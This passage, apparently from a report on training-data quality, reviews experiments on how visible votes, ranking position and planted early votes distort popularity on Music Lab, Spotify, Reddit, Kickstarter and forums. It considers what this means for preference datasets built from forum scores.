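A laboratory experiment with ten songs fits Krumme and colleagues' account. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) report in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* that the researchers found no evidence of social influence, probably because participants had time to try every song. If the same is true of forums, influence should distort a thread with five replies much less than one with five hundred, where most readers see only the replies near the top.

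In Epstein and colleagues' own experiment, website visitors voted on AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. The pictures' success again became more unequal and less predictable when people could see earlier votes. But the experiment can't show whether seeing votes changed how much people liked the pictures, because the website showed popular pictures larger and a picture makes its impression as soon as someone sees it.

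If influence only affects which songs people try, a site can measure a song's quality by dividing its downloads by its listens, however much exposure it got. Abeliuk and colleagues simulated a market of 50 songs under this assumption and recovered the true qualities quickly and accurately. Showing people earlier downloads increased total downloads when the site ranked songs to make the best use of quality, appeal and influence together. Ranking by raw popularity did not reliably identify the best songs. So visible counts needn't do harm if a site doesn't also use them to measure quality.

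This correction requires a record of how many people tried each item, which forum operators may have but public vote datasets lack. It also requires that social influence affect only whether people try an item, not how much they like it, which Abeliuk and colleagues assume in their simulation. If a high count also makes people like an item more, dividing by the number of people who tried it still leaves a distorted figure.

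Without the correction, collecting more votes does little good. Krumme and colleagues extended their list simulation from 2,500 listens to 100,000. Without influence, unpredictability fell to about 1% of its earlier value, because chance differences disappear in large samples, but with influence it fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. People found better songs over time, with downloads rising from 39 to 51 per hundred listens, but the songs' popularity still differed between worlds. The score of a comment with thousands of points may therefore depend as much on its first few votes as the score of a comment with dozens.

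### Influence between listeners on Spotify

Music Lab used unknown songs and anonymous counts. In *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025) looked for influence in ordinary listening on Spotify, a music streaming service where users can follow each other. They examined what happened in 2016 when a user's contact adopted an artist the user had never adopted. Their data included 15.6 million such exposures across 1,521 moderately popular artists.

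People tend to follow others who share their tastes, so two friends may discover the same band without either influencing the other. To account for this, Arvidsson and colleagues used playlists to describe each user's taste along 300 dimensions, roughly corresponding to subgenres, and compared exposed users with unexposed users who had similar tastes and habits. Exposure made a user 3.6 times as likely to adopt the artist within a week. When they compared exposed users with randomly chosen ones instead, the figure was 9.6, so ignoring shared taste would have greatly exaggerated the influence.

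Even with this increase, only about one exposure in 860 was followed by an adoption. Exposure raised the chance of adoption to about 4.1 times its usual level for artists who fitted a user's existing taste poorly, and about 3.5 times for those who fitted it well. But nearly 90% of the adoptions that followed an exposure involved artists in the better-fitting half, whom users might well have chosen without their friends' influence.

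Arvidsson and colleagues then simulated how such influence would affect the popularity of 100 artists among 500 listeners. When people copied only those with the same preferences, the artists' rank order stayed close to what initial tastes would predict, even when influence was strong. The order changed substantially only when influence was both strong and "wide", meaning that it also led people to things outside their usual range. Linköping University (2025), where the researchers work, explains that partial overlap in taste is crucial, because friends with identical tastes have nothing new to offer each other and people with nothing in common have little influence on each other.

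On this account, votes in a small forum of like-minded people should follow their tastes more closely than votes in a large, mixed one. Arvidsson and colleagues did not test this on forums, and the simulations in their supplement rely on a demanding condition, that other people's choices carry 75% to 99% of the weight in each decision. The Spotify data show that influence exists outside the laboratory, but not that it is strong enough to reorder the charts.

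### When one of the answers is right

People can usually tell whether they like a song by listening to it, but they can't always tell whether an answer about tax law or a programming error is correct by reading it. Unsure readers have a reason to consider other people's approval when voting, as well as when deciding what to read. Krumme and colleagues' finding that social influence affects only which songs people try may therefore not extend to answers.

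In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with about 1,800 paid online workers. The ten questions had objectively correct but hard-to-judge answers, such as the number of dots in a picture. One group wrote down their own guesses. The other two chose between two randomly generated answers, shown one above the other. When the page gave no information about the order, people chose the top answer 52% of the time. When the page described the top answer as the most popular, although the order was random, they chose it 59% of the time. Everyone choosing could see both answers, so unequal exposure can't explain the difference.

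Burghardt and colleagues explain the choices with a model in which some people pick at random, some pick the top answer regardless of its quality, and the rest pick whichever answer is closer to their own guess. Without the popularity label, 28% picked at random, and 5% of the others took the top answer. With the label, 8% picked at random, and 21% of the others took the top answer. The share who judged the answers for themselves was therefore about 68% without the label and 73% with it. The label seems mainly to have led people who would have picked at random to follow the crowd. This still makes the totals less reliable, because followers' errors, unlike random picks, don't cancel out.

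Even a modest number of followers can keep the worse answer on top. Suppose 20% of voters always choose the top answer, and 60% of the others prefer the better one. If the better answer starts on top, it gets 20% + (80% × 60%) = 68% of the votes. If it starts at the bottom, it gets only 48%, so the worse answer keeps the lead. In general, ranking by popularity is certain to put the better answer first in the end only if the share of independent judges who prefer it exceeds

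1 / (2 × (1 − share of voters who always choose the top answer))

With 20% followers, this threshold is 62.5%. In Burghardt and colleagues' simulations, when two answers were close in quality, the worse one often stayed ahead even after 20,000 votes, especially if it started with a few extra votes. They suggest this explains why the best and worst Music Lab songs ranked roughly where they should have, while the middling ones could rank anywhere.

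In this two-answer setting, a developer could prevent most false labels by using only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, as Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for their Reddit data. With 20% followers, the worse answer can't settle at more than 60% of the votes, or one and a half times the other answer's total, so the filter would remove these false labels once enough votes had come in. The filter is much less effective on a long page. Participants in the ranked Music Lab list were about ten times as likely to try the top song as a middling one, and a tenfold difference in exposure can easily double a score without any difference in quality.

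Burghardt and colleagues also propose a correction that weights each vote by which answer was on top when the person cast it, so a vote for the lower answer counts more than a vote for the upper one. In simulations, this did at least as well as ranking by popularity and often better after 20 to 50 votes. Like dividing downloads by listens, the correction needs information that a final score doesn't contain.

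The dot-counting task probably overstates some of the problems with voting on real answers. The workers earned 50 cents whether or not they chose well, and they could not check their answers or discuss the question. On a programming forum, someone can run the code and report that it fails, which is the kind of public evidence that breaks a cascade. But Burghardt and colleagues point out that their workers chose the top answer about as often as Stack Exchange voters do, so the experiment may be close to actual behaviour.

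Music Lab, by contrast, may understate social influence on a forum. Salganik and colleagues expected this influence to be far stronger in real markets, partly because their participants had relatively few songs to choose from and could not share opinions. Participants also got to keep the songs they downloaded, which gave them a reason to consult their own taste, whereas upvoters get nothing for their vote. All 48 songs became available at the same time, so none had the head start that an early forum reply gets. Participants couldn't vote a song down, so the experiment can't show whether early disapproval is as persistent as early success. The download counts were genuine, although two of the researchers later ran a version with false ones.

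## How much do planted downloads and votes change the outcome?

In experiments on working websites, one planted upvote raised the average final score of comments on a news site by 25% and that of posts on Reddit by 11%. A planted downvote had no lasting effect on the news site, which listed comments by time, but on Reddit, where votes affect position, it cut the average score of comments by 37%. Something that people like much more than its rivals usually overcomes a bad start, but when the difference in quality is small, recovery can take more votes than most forum threads get.

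### Turning the music charts upside down

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts used false download counts in Music Lab to test whether a song could become popular because people believed it already was. Of the 12,207 participants, those who could see download counts chose from a list of 48 songs with the most downloaded at the top. The researchers let real downloads build up, then inverted the counts in two worlds for everyone who arrived afterwards and left them unchanged in a third. In the inverted worlds, the most popular song swapped download counts and list positions with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on.

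The song that had been most popular before the inversion recovered, but most of the others did not. In the unchanged world, the final ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking by people who chose without seeing any counts (1 would be perfect agreement). In the inverted worlds, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.45. So the false counts considerably weakened the link between popularity and taste but didn't reverse it.

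People also downloaded less in the inverted worlds. Each had about 2,200 downloads, 24% fewer than the 2,898 in the unchanged world, probably because the false chart led people to try worse songs, which they then chose not to keep. If a high count had made a bad song sound as good as a good one, the total should have stayed about the same. The drop fits Krumme and colleagues' conclusion that counts mostly affect what people try.

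The songs were still changing places when the experiment ended, so Salganik and Watts extrapolated their final ranks. The finding that most songs did not recover therefore depends partly on a projection. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, read the same data more optimistically after re-examining the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped download counts. In 20 of them, the swap had favoured the song that independent listeners liked less. The worse song's lead shrank after the swap in all 20, and in most of them new participants downloaded the better song more often. Even the best song, which started at the bottom of the list, got more downloads than the worst from the later half of participants, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

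Van de Rijt argues that a false lead lasts only if new people choose the worse option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 95% of early choices went to an option that only 15% of people would pick on their own. If newcomers give equal weight to the crowd and to their own taste, 55% of them will choose it. That is still a majority, but it lowers the option's overall share, so the next people see a smaller majority and are less likely to choose the option.

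Older laboratory experiments suggest that people follow the crowd too little for its errors to last. In Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which line matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They gave that answer 37% of the time, but only 9% when one person before them had answered correctly. Van de Rijt also reanalysed a laboratory test of information cascades, in which participants earned money for guessing which of two urns a ball came from. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were also wrong. Participants relied on their own evidence more than the cascade model predicts, which made the group's errors less stable.

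He then ran an experiment long enough to see the final result. He gave online workers seven choices between two pictures, pieces of music or texts, and made the less popular option in each look like the favourite. The better option eventually took the lead in all seven.

These results don't contradict those of Salganik and Watts, because a lead can shrink steadily and still be large when counting stops. A developer who copies votes from a forum gets the totals at that moment. Van de Rijt also limits his argument to settings where people can easily reach the unpopular options. Participants in his experiment could see both options, but a low-scoring comment on a forum may be far down the page or hidden.

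His reanalysis of the original Music Lab data suggests that position matters. In the grid, where popularity did not affect a song's position, the average correlation between downloads and independent taste rose from 0.63 in the first half of downloads to 0.78 in the second. Even without social influence, he could have expected at most 0.79 from samples of that size, so the correction was almost complete. In the ranked list, which is more like a forum, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected maximum of 0.75, and the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds.

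### What four fake downloads do

In the urn model, with the setting that Krumme and colleagues found for the ranked list, the name of an average song carries as much weight as about 4.2 downloads. Four fake downloads therefore raise the song's weight to about 8.2. If no other song has any downloads yet and every position is equally visible, the chance that the next listener tries the song rises from 2.1% to 4.0%.

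Now take two equally good songs, one of which has the four fake downloads. The boosted song gets the next listener with probability

8.2 / (8.2 + 4.2) = 66%

If people are equally likely to download either song after hearing it, real downloads also arrive in this ratio on average, so the expected share stays at 66% no matter how many more people come. Deleting the four fake downloads after thousands of real ones would hardly change the share. A single fake download would give an expected share of 55%, and twenty would give 85%. In the grid, where names counted for more, four fake downloads would give only 55%.

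The outcome of any one run is much less certain. The boosted song's long-run share follows a beta distribution with parameters 8.2 and 4.2, so it finishes behind its equal about 12% of the time. Without the fake downloads, each song would finish ahead half the time.

If one song is better, the planted start eventually stops mattering. Altszyler, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Transient dynamics in trial-offer markets with social influence*, worked out the typical path of a market with two products. If the worse song has the four fake downloads, their solution becomes:

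better song's weight / 4.2 = (worse song's weight / 8.2)^r

A song's weight is its downloads plus the value of its name. The quality ratio, r, is the better song's chance of being downloaded by someone who hears it, divided by the worse song's chance. Since r is greater than 1, the better song's weight eventually overtakes the other's, and the gap keeps growing. The table shows how many downloads each song has when the better one catches up, including the four fake downloads.

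| Advantage of the better song | Downloads each when it catches up |
|---|---|
| Twice as good | 12 |
| 50% better | 27 |
| 20% better | about 230 |
| 10% better | about 6,800 |
| 5% better | about 5.7 million |

A song that is 50% better overcomes the four fake downloads almost at once, while one that is 10% better needs thousands of downloads to do so. The two raspberry replies ended with 340 and 166 points, so a thread of that size would end long before a 10% difference could show. Even with nothing planted, chance can delay the better product. In one set of simulations by Altszyler and colleagues, each product's name was worth one purchase and the worse product was 80% as good as the better one. After 1,000 purchases, the worse product was still ahead in 20% of the runs.

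These calculations assume that both songs stay equally visible. If the site puts the leading song on top and the top position gets 20% more attention, r must be divided by 1.2. For a song that is 10% better, that gives about 0.92, which is below 1, so the better song would typically never catch up. Burghardt and colleagues found the same trap with two answers.

The model also assumes that influence works the same way on a website as it did among Music Lab's listeners, and that each extra download adds the same weight. Researchers have directly tested the effect of larger gifts.

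### Do larger gifts bring larger returns?

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues gave early support to randomly chosen people on four websites and watched what happened next. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, describes the design:

- On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, they took 200 new projects with no funding and donated to 100 of them.
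- On Epinions, a review site that paid reviewers according to readers' ratings, they took 305 unrated reviews that they considered very helpful, and rated a random subset "very helpful".
- On Wikipedia, they took 521 of the most productive 1% of editors and gave some of them an award of the kind that editors give each other.
- On Change.org, a petition site, they took 200 new petitions and added a dozen signatures to 100 of them.

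Chance decided who received support, so merit can't explain later differences between the groups. The results for the last three sites come from SUNY, the state university system where van de Rijt then worked, and those for Kickstarter come from Healy.

| Site | Measure of later success | No gift | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Projects that attracted another donor | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | Reviews that others rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
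| Wikipedia | Editors who received another award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | Petitions that attracted another signature | 52% | 66% |

The gap also appeared in the amount of later support. Kickstarter projects that received a gift got an average of 2.49 further donations, compared with 1.11 for the others. On Epinions, reviews that the researchers had rated received 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* interprets the experiments as showing that an early success multiplies the later rate of success by a roughly constant amount. The urn model has the same property, since the expected ratio between two equally good songs stays at its planted starting value.

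To test whether larger gifts had more effect, the researchers gave another set of Kickstarter projects no donation, one donation of 1% of the funding goal, or four such donations that appeared to come from different people. Other donors then gave to 32% of the projects with no donation, 74% of those with one and 87% of those with four. The first donation raised the share by 42 percentage points, while the next three together added only 13, an increase that was not statistically significant. Kang says in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that the initial boost is what matters, and that help has much more effect on people who start with very little.

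Part of this is unavoidable, because the share of projects that attract any later donations can't exceed 100%. The number of later donations has no such ceiling. Van de Rijt reports that projects with four gifts received 8.16 times as many later donations as those with none, but only 1.91 times as many as those with one. An urn model adjusted to match the 8.16 would predict about 2.9 times as many for four gifts as for one. Returns therefore seem to diminish somewhat faster than in the urn model, though the 1.91 is too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. On Epinions, reviews with four planted ratings received slightly fewer later ratings than reviews with one.

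The gifts also helped early progress more than final success. Van de Rijt notes that the number of Kickstarter projects reaching their funding goal did not differ between the groups. Planted gifts can attract a few more supporters without making an unattractive project succeed.

The Change.org result was the weakest of the four. Petitions given a dozen planted signatures later attracted an average of 2.32 further signatures, against 1.74 for the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, repeated the experiment with 400 petitions of their own, all calling for higher taxes to reduce inequality. They gave each petition 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. These numbers were too low to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so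 the extra signatures changed the count visitors saw but not how many people saw the petition.

After the researchers excluded people who had signed several of the petitions, those that started with 5 signatures attracted an average of 0.47 further signatures, and those that started with 59 attracted 0.81. They estimated that it took about 150 planted signatures to produce one real one. The increase is about 70%, but hardly anyone was looking at these petitions. A visible count can't have much effect when few people see it, but a forum that ranks by votes would also show posts with more votes to more people.

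These results suggest that someone trying to influence a forum with little effort would do better to give one early vote to each of many comments than to give many votes to one comment. Healy quotes the researchers' warning that businesses could sell such early support, and their expectation that it would work less well for campaigns that already have some support.

### One vote on a news site

Ethayarajh and colleagues, who built SHP, base their warning about herding on an experiment reported in *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013). Over five months, the experiment randomly assigned 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site resembling Reddit to receive an upvote, a downvote or nothing when posted. According to iiab.live's copy of the Wikipedia article *Social influence bias*, 4,049 got an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, in proportion to how often the site's users cast each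 kind. The other 95,290 served for comparison.

The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. The effect accumulated, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* adds that they were 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating.

A planted downvote led other people to downvote the comment, but it attracted even more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair rating. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive and not statistically significant, so there is no evidence that planted downvotes lowered a comment's overall rating on this site.

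The site listed comments by time, not by score, so the planted upvote couldn't raise a comment's position. This makes the experiment a purer test of herding than Music Lab's ranked list. But a higher count might still have raised scores, either by making readers think better of the comment or by drawing votes from a different group of people, such as those who upvote almost everything. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team followed the same users across many comments to separate the two. Planted votes did bring in more voters, but the researchers found little evidence that these voters were more inclined to upvote in general. The same groups of users cast a larger proportion of upvotes when they saw a planted one. Taylor concludes that a change of opinion was at least part of the effect.

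This finding casts doubt on dividing upvotes by viewers, the correction that works for songs, because the result is too high if a visible upvote makes viewers more willing to add their own. The finding needn't contradict the Music Lab result, since people there kept the songs they downloaded and so had more reason to consult their own taste.

MIT News reports that herding appeared under politics, culture and society, and business, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Votes on technical forums such as those on Stack Exchange may therefore be less prone to herding. But the 4,049 upvoted comments were spread across all seven subjects, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in some of them.

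### The same test on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tried the same thing on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, their program picked the newest post and assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. A second program did the same for the newest comment on the top post in Reddit's "rising" list. The programs cast each vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the final score and removed their own vote from it.

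The post experiment covered 93,019 posts, split almost evenly. The comment experiment covered 96,486 comments, of which 35,704 got an upvote, 31,830 a downvote and 28,952 nothing. The average effects were:

| Planted vote | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | 11% higher | No significant change |
| One downvote | 5% lower | 37% lower |

The planted votes affected posts more unevenly than the averages show. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report of the post experiment, found that a planted upvote left the median score at 2 but made a post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A planted downvote lowered the median to 1. Most posts got little attention with or without a planted upvote, but a few that might have become popular anyway were more likely to do so. Glenski and Weninger attribute the rise mainly to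 visibility, since an upvote moves a post up the page and most votes on Reddit are upvotes.

WebText, the GPT-2 training set, had a threshold of 3 points. A typical post ended on 2, so one planted vote would bring it to the threshold. That direct effect would matter more than any herding that followed.

The comment results matter most for SHP, because its labels compare comments, not posts. Taken at face value, they mean that one planted upvote barely changes a comment's average score, while one planted downvote lowers it by more than a third.

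The finding on upvotes is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because comment scores are extremely uneven. Most comments get no votes and a few get thousands, so chance differences among those few can hide a moderate change in the average. Tests that compare the whole distribution of scores, and are less sensitive to extreme ones, did find a difference between upvoted comments and untouched ones. The difference shrank the longer the program waited to vote, and was no longer significant when it waited an hour. An early upvote therefore probably helps a comment on Reddit, though the experiment doesn't show how much it adds to the score on average.

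The downvote finding has a different weakness. If comments had equal odds of landing in each group, each group should have had about 32,160, and chance would rarely shift that by more than 400. The groups were off by as much as 3,500. Either the program did not assign votes evenly or some comments dropped out before the final count. If low-scoring comments were more likely to drop out of the untouched group, its average would be too high and the 37% would be an overestimate. The paper doesn't explain the imbalance, so the direction of the downvote effect seems more trustworthy than its exact size.

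### Why a downvote could hurt on one site and not the other

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the sites ordered comments differently. On the news site, a comment with a planted downvote stayed where it was, so people who thought the vote unfair could still see the comment and correct the vote. Reddit ranked comments by their votes and showed only the top 200 by default. Glenski and Weninger suspect that, in a large thread, one downvote was sometimes enough to push a new comment out of view, which would have kept readers from correcting the vote.

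Friendship may have contributed too. Users of the news site could mark others as friends or enemies, and Watts, in MIT News, describes the correction as friends stepping in. Glenski and Weninger found little sign of friendship on Reddit, where more than 99.9% of comments were replies to someone the writer had never replied to before. Watts also asks whether the news site's users were unusually positive, in which case the correction might not happen elsewhere.

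The weak effect of upvotes on Reddit comments is harder to explain, since ranking by votes should have strengthened it. Glenski and Weninger point out that a reply's visibility on Reddit depends partly on the comment it answers. Many people may already have seen a reply beneath a popular comment, while one deep in an ignored exchange may have stayed hidden even with an extra vote. They did not record each comment's position, so they could not test this. SHP includes only direct replies to a post, which compete for position, so upvotes may matter more in SHP than in the experiment.

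A label depends on which of two comments scores higher, and neither team reported how often a planted vote reversed that order. The average effects give a rough idea. If an upvote raises a comment's final score by 25%, it can put that comment ahead only of rivals that would have led by less than 25%. If a downvote lowers a score by 37%, it can erase a lead of up to about 60%, since a score of 160 would fall to about 100. Using only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, as Ethayarajh and colleagues advise, would remove most false labels caused by a single vote of average effect, but not those where the vote had a much larger effect, as it must have had for some of the comments included in the 37% average.

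A planted downvote produces a false label in SHP only when it falls on the earlier comment, because SHP includes a pair only if the later comment wins. Suppose the earlier of two comments would have finished with 100 points and the later with 70. SHP would leave this pair out. But if a rival downvotes the earlier comment in its first minutes and it ends with 30 points, the pair enters the dataset with the later comment as the winner, at more than twice the other's score. If the downvote instead leaves the earlier comment with fewer than 2 points, it does less harm, because SHP excludes the comment and therefore the pair.

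Users can downvote competing posts or comments to improve the relative rank of their own, a tactic Glenski and Weninger call reverse vote nudging. It needs only one account and leaves no suspicious votes on the comment that benefits, so a forum that checked only the votes on successful comments would miss it.

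## How closely do real forum scores match independent judgment?

Experiments with planted votes show that a score can be pushed away from what people prefer, but they don't measure how far ordinary scores already differ from those preferences. Stoddard tried to infer this difference from voting records, while Glenski and colleagues showed pairs of Reddit images to people who couldn't see the scores. Both found that the higher-scoring of two items was usually the better one, but not often enough to rely on the scores for any single pair.

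### Working backwards from the votes

For about two weeks in 2014, Stoddard recorded the position and votes of articles every ten minutes on Hacker News, a site for sharing technology links, and in five large subreddits. Because articles move up and down the page, the records show how many votes the same article gets near the top and further down. With enough articles, one can estimate how much attention each position brings, then see which articles get more votes than their position would explain.

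Stoddard did this with a Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts:

expected votes in ten minutes = e^(quality + position + a × age + b × log(score))

The method estimates one quality number for each article and one number for each position. It also estimates a, which measures how quickly interest fades, and b, which measures how much a high visible score attracts further votes. Because the terms are added in an exponent, their effects multiply. Suppose position 10 gets twice as much attention as position 40. Then an article that gets 12 votes in ten minutes at position 10 has the same estimated quality as one of the same age and score that gets 6 in ten minutes at position 40. Stoddard could then calculate the score each article would have received if all had been shown to the same number of people. For Reddit, he also adjusted for the share of votes that were downvotes.

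He had no independent judgments of the articles to compare with his estimates, so he tested the method on Music Lab. He fitted a similar formula to the eight worlds where people saw download counts, then predicted how often people who saw no counts would download each song. The predictions were too low overall but got the songs' relative popularity almost exactly right. This was easier than the Reddit task because he had eight histories for each song and only one for each article.

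The table shows how closely the ranking by estimated quality correlated with the rankings by final score and by estimated number of views.

| Source | Quality and score | Quality and views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Music Lab | 0.57 | 0.35 |

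Few mediocre articles became hits and few excellent ones ended with low scores, but articles of similar quality often had very different scores. Weaker articles got more exposure on Hacker News than on Reddit, perhaps because Hacker News users can't downvote articles. Even so, scores on Hacker News followed quality more closely than on any of the subreddits.

Training labels are based on pairs, so it helps to convert these correlations into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random articles is the better one. If quality and score follow a joint bell-curve distribution, that chance is about 69% for a correlation of 0.54 and about 80% for a correlation of 0.80.

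These figures are probably too favourable, because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score. Lucky votes that an article's position, age and score don't explain would raise both its final score and its estimated quality. The method also didn't always separate the effect of position from that of herding. In r/news and r/pics, the full formula gave positions 200 to 300 more views than the top 50, so Stoddard dropped the score term for those two subreddits. The quality estimates for those subreddits may therefore include some herding.

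### What people preferred without seeing the scores

GuessTheKarma avoids this circularity because the people who judged the images were not the people who had voted on them. Its 2,660 players made 20,674 choices in 2017 between images in 400 pairs from eight subreddits, or about 50 choices per pair. Glenski and colleagues found that in 68% of pairs (margin of error 4.6 percentage points), most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score.

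Players agreed with the scores much more often when the gap between two images was large. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit by score and the other was in the bottom half, most players preferred the higher-scoring image almost 90% of the time. Glenski and colleagues conclude that score differences among images in the top quarter mean little. The 90% figure is less certain than the overall one because few pairs had very large gaps.

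Stoddard calls popularity a stronger reflection of quality than he expected, while Glenski and colleagues call Reddit scores relatively poor predictors of preference, but their results are similar. Stoddard's correlation for r/pics, one of the subreddits in the game, corresponds to about 72% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68% for the game as a whole.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. If 55% of all potential players prefer one image, a sample of 50 will favour the other about one time in five. Many pairs seem to have been close, since players agreed strongly on only about a tenth of them. The players may also have had different tastes from the original voters, since many came from a subreddit about web games and they saw the images months or years after the votes. On the other hand, Glenski and colleagues left out pairs in which both images had below-average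 scores, after players in early trials complained that these were too hard. Including them would probably have lowered the 68%.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, reanalysed the same choices to measure how much information a Reddit score contains. For predicting which of two images the next player would prefer, knowing which one scored higher on Reddit was as useful as first asking 2.39 other players. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, so nearly all the information that the same number of independent votes would have provided was missing. The calculation used only which image scored higher, not by how much, so it understates how much a developer can learn from a very large gap. But many training labels also discard the size of the gap.

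Evidence about comments is harder to interpret. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rate 3.2 million replies in 11 mental health subreddits on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy and practical advice. A reply's rank by votes correlated at only 0.08 with its average rating. Replies posted in the first half hour got more upvotes than those posted in the next half hour, despite having lower ratings. They also got more upvotes than in a simulation where each voter chose at random among the replies already posted, so their extra time on the page can't fully explain the advantage.

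This suggests that votes on comments may be much less reliable than votes on links and images, but GPT-4's ratings are not independent human judgments. Readers may upvote a reply for being funny or blunt, and the seven qualities don't include either. The top tenth of replies had lower ratings than the next tenth, but this reversed when Ye and colleagues ordered replies with equal votes randomly instead of oldest first. That result has little bearing on training labels, because SHP never pairs comments with equal scores.

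### Good posts that nobody noticed

Stoddard could estimate quality only for articles that received some attention. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News while he collected data, but only about 1,500 reached the main ranking. The typical Reddit article in his analysis had 38 votes. His correlations therefore describe how well votes sort the articles that people noticed. The ignored articles may include many that readers would have liked.

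Chance strongly affects which articles get noticed. Stoddard compared Hacker News stories that entered the main ranking within half an hour of submission, each with exactly three upvotes. Whether such a story started on the first or second page depended mainly on the other stories ranked at that moment. Stories that started on page one finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those on page two and 4 for those on page three.

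People sometimes post the same link more than once, and comparing the results is another way to see the effect of luck. In a 2013 study of r/pics, Gilbert found that users had ignored about 52% of popular links the first time someone posted them (recounted in Olson, 2015, *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*). Gilbert started with links that eventually became popular, so we can't use the 52% to estimate how many ignored posts deserved better. But the finding shows that being ignored once is weak evidence that people dislike something.

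Luck is only one reason that scores differ between attempts. Gilbert suggested that the time of day, the poster's knowledge of the community and the wording could all matter, according to Nieman Lab. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) describes a study by Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec of images that people had submitted an average of 7.9 times each. An image could do better on a later attempt, and a new title that suited the subreddit improved its chances. A score therefore partly measures the title and the choice of audience, even when a developer wants it to measure the content.

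Reposting corrects some of these failures. Stoddard examined 61,110 YouTube videos posted to r/videos in 2012. Among those that had over a million YouTube views and became popular on Reddit, 41% needed at least one repost. Users also posted the most-watched videos more often, an average of 3.6 times compared with 1.5 for all videos. Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager at the time, told Nieman Lab that the site exists for its readers, not for the people submitting links, so it isn't necessarily bad if something catches on only at the third attempt.

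This helps with datasets like WebText, because a page needed only one successful link to qualify. It does little for preference data made from comments, since people rarely repost the same reply in the same thread. Whether a dataset labels unnoticed replies as worse then depends on its rules. SHP's minimum of 2 points removes most replies that nobody saw, while Askell and colleagues' formula for Stack Exchange ranks an unnoticed answer below any answer with an upvote.

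### Whose votes make up the score

Glenski and colleagues roughly estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) analysed almost two million votes in 18 subreddits and found that the most active 10% of users had cast 86% of them. These users had all chosen to make their votes public and may not be typical.

An active user still gets only one vote per comment, so this concentration distorts scores only if active voters want different things from everyone else. Voters' tastes do vary. When He and colleagues tried to predict how particular users would vote on a post, the majority opinion of other voters was right 65.9% of the time, while a model that had learned from each user's past votes was right 82% of the time. Scores combine these tastes in proportion to how often each person votes.

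Cura is a system that lets a community's administrators choose which members' preferences are used to select posts. A model predicts which posts those members would upvote, based on the text and on other people's votes. On r/teenagers, He and colleagues got noticeably different pages depending on whether they chose members who were also active in r/Feminism or in r/MensRights. The group can also include people who read often but seldom vote, as long as they have voted a few times. A developer could use the same approach to estimate what a whole readership wants, but would need to know who cast each vote, which Reddit doesn't normally make public.

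Medvedev and colleagues cite research finding that Reddit users mostly vote on posts after glancing at the title, without properly reading the content. If so, a link's score reflects its headline more than the page, but a model trained on WebText learned from the page. People voting on comments may read more, since the text is already in front of them.

### Correcting the votes afterwards

Liu and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Voting Adjustment (CVA), is an attempt to remove position bias and herding together. It uses the order in which people voted on Stack Exchange answers, and treats each vote as evidence that depends on the circumstances. An upvote for an answer at the bottom of the page counts for more than one for the answer at the top, and a vote against the majority counts for more than a vote with it. The probability that the next vote on an answer is an upvote is

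P(upvote) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where

x = quality + λ × (share of upvotes so far) + ν × (relative length) + β / (1 + rank)

The top answer has rank 1. Each community has its own λ, which measures herding, and β, which measures position bias. ν measures the effect of an answer's length relative to that of other answers to the same question. The method searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable, with a penalty for extreme values.

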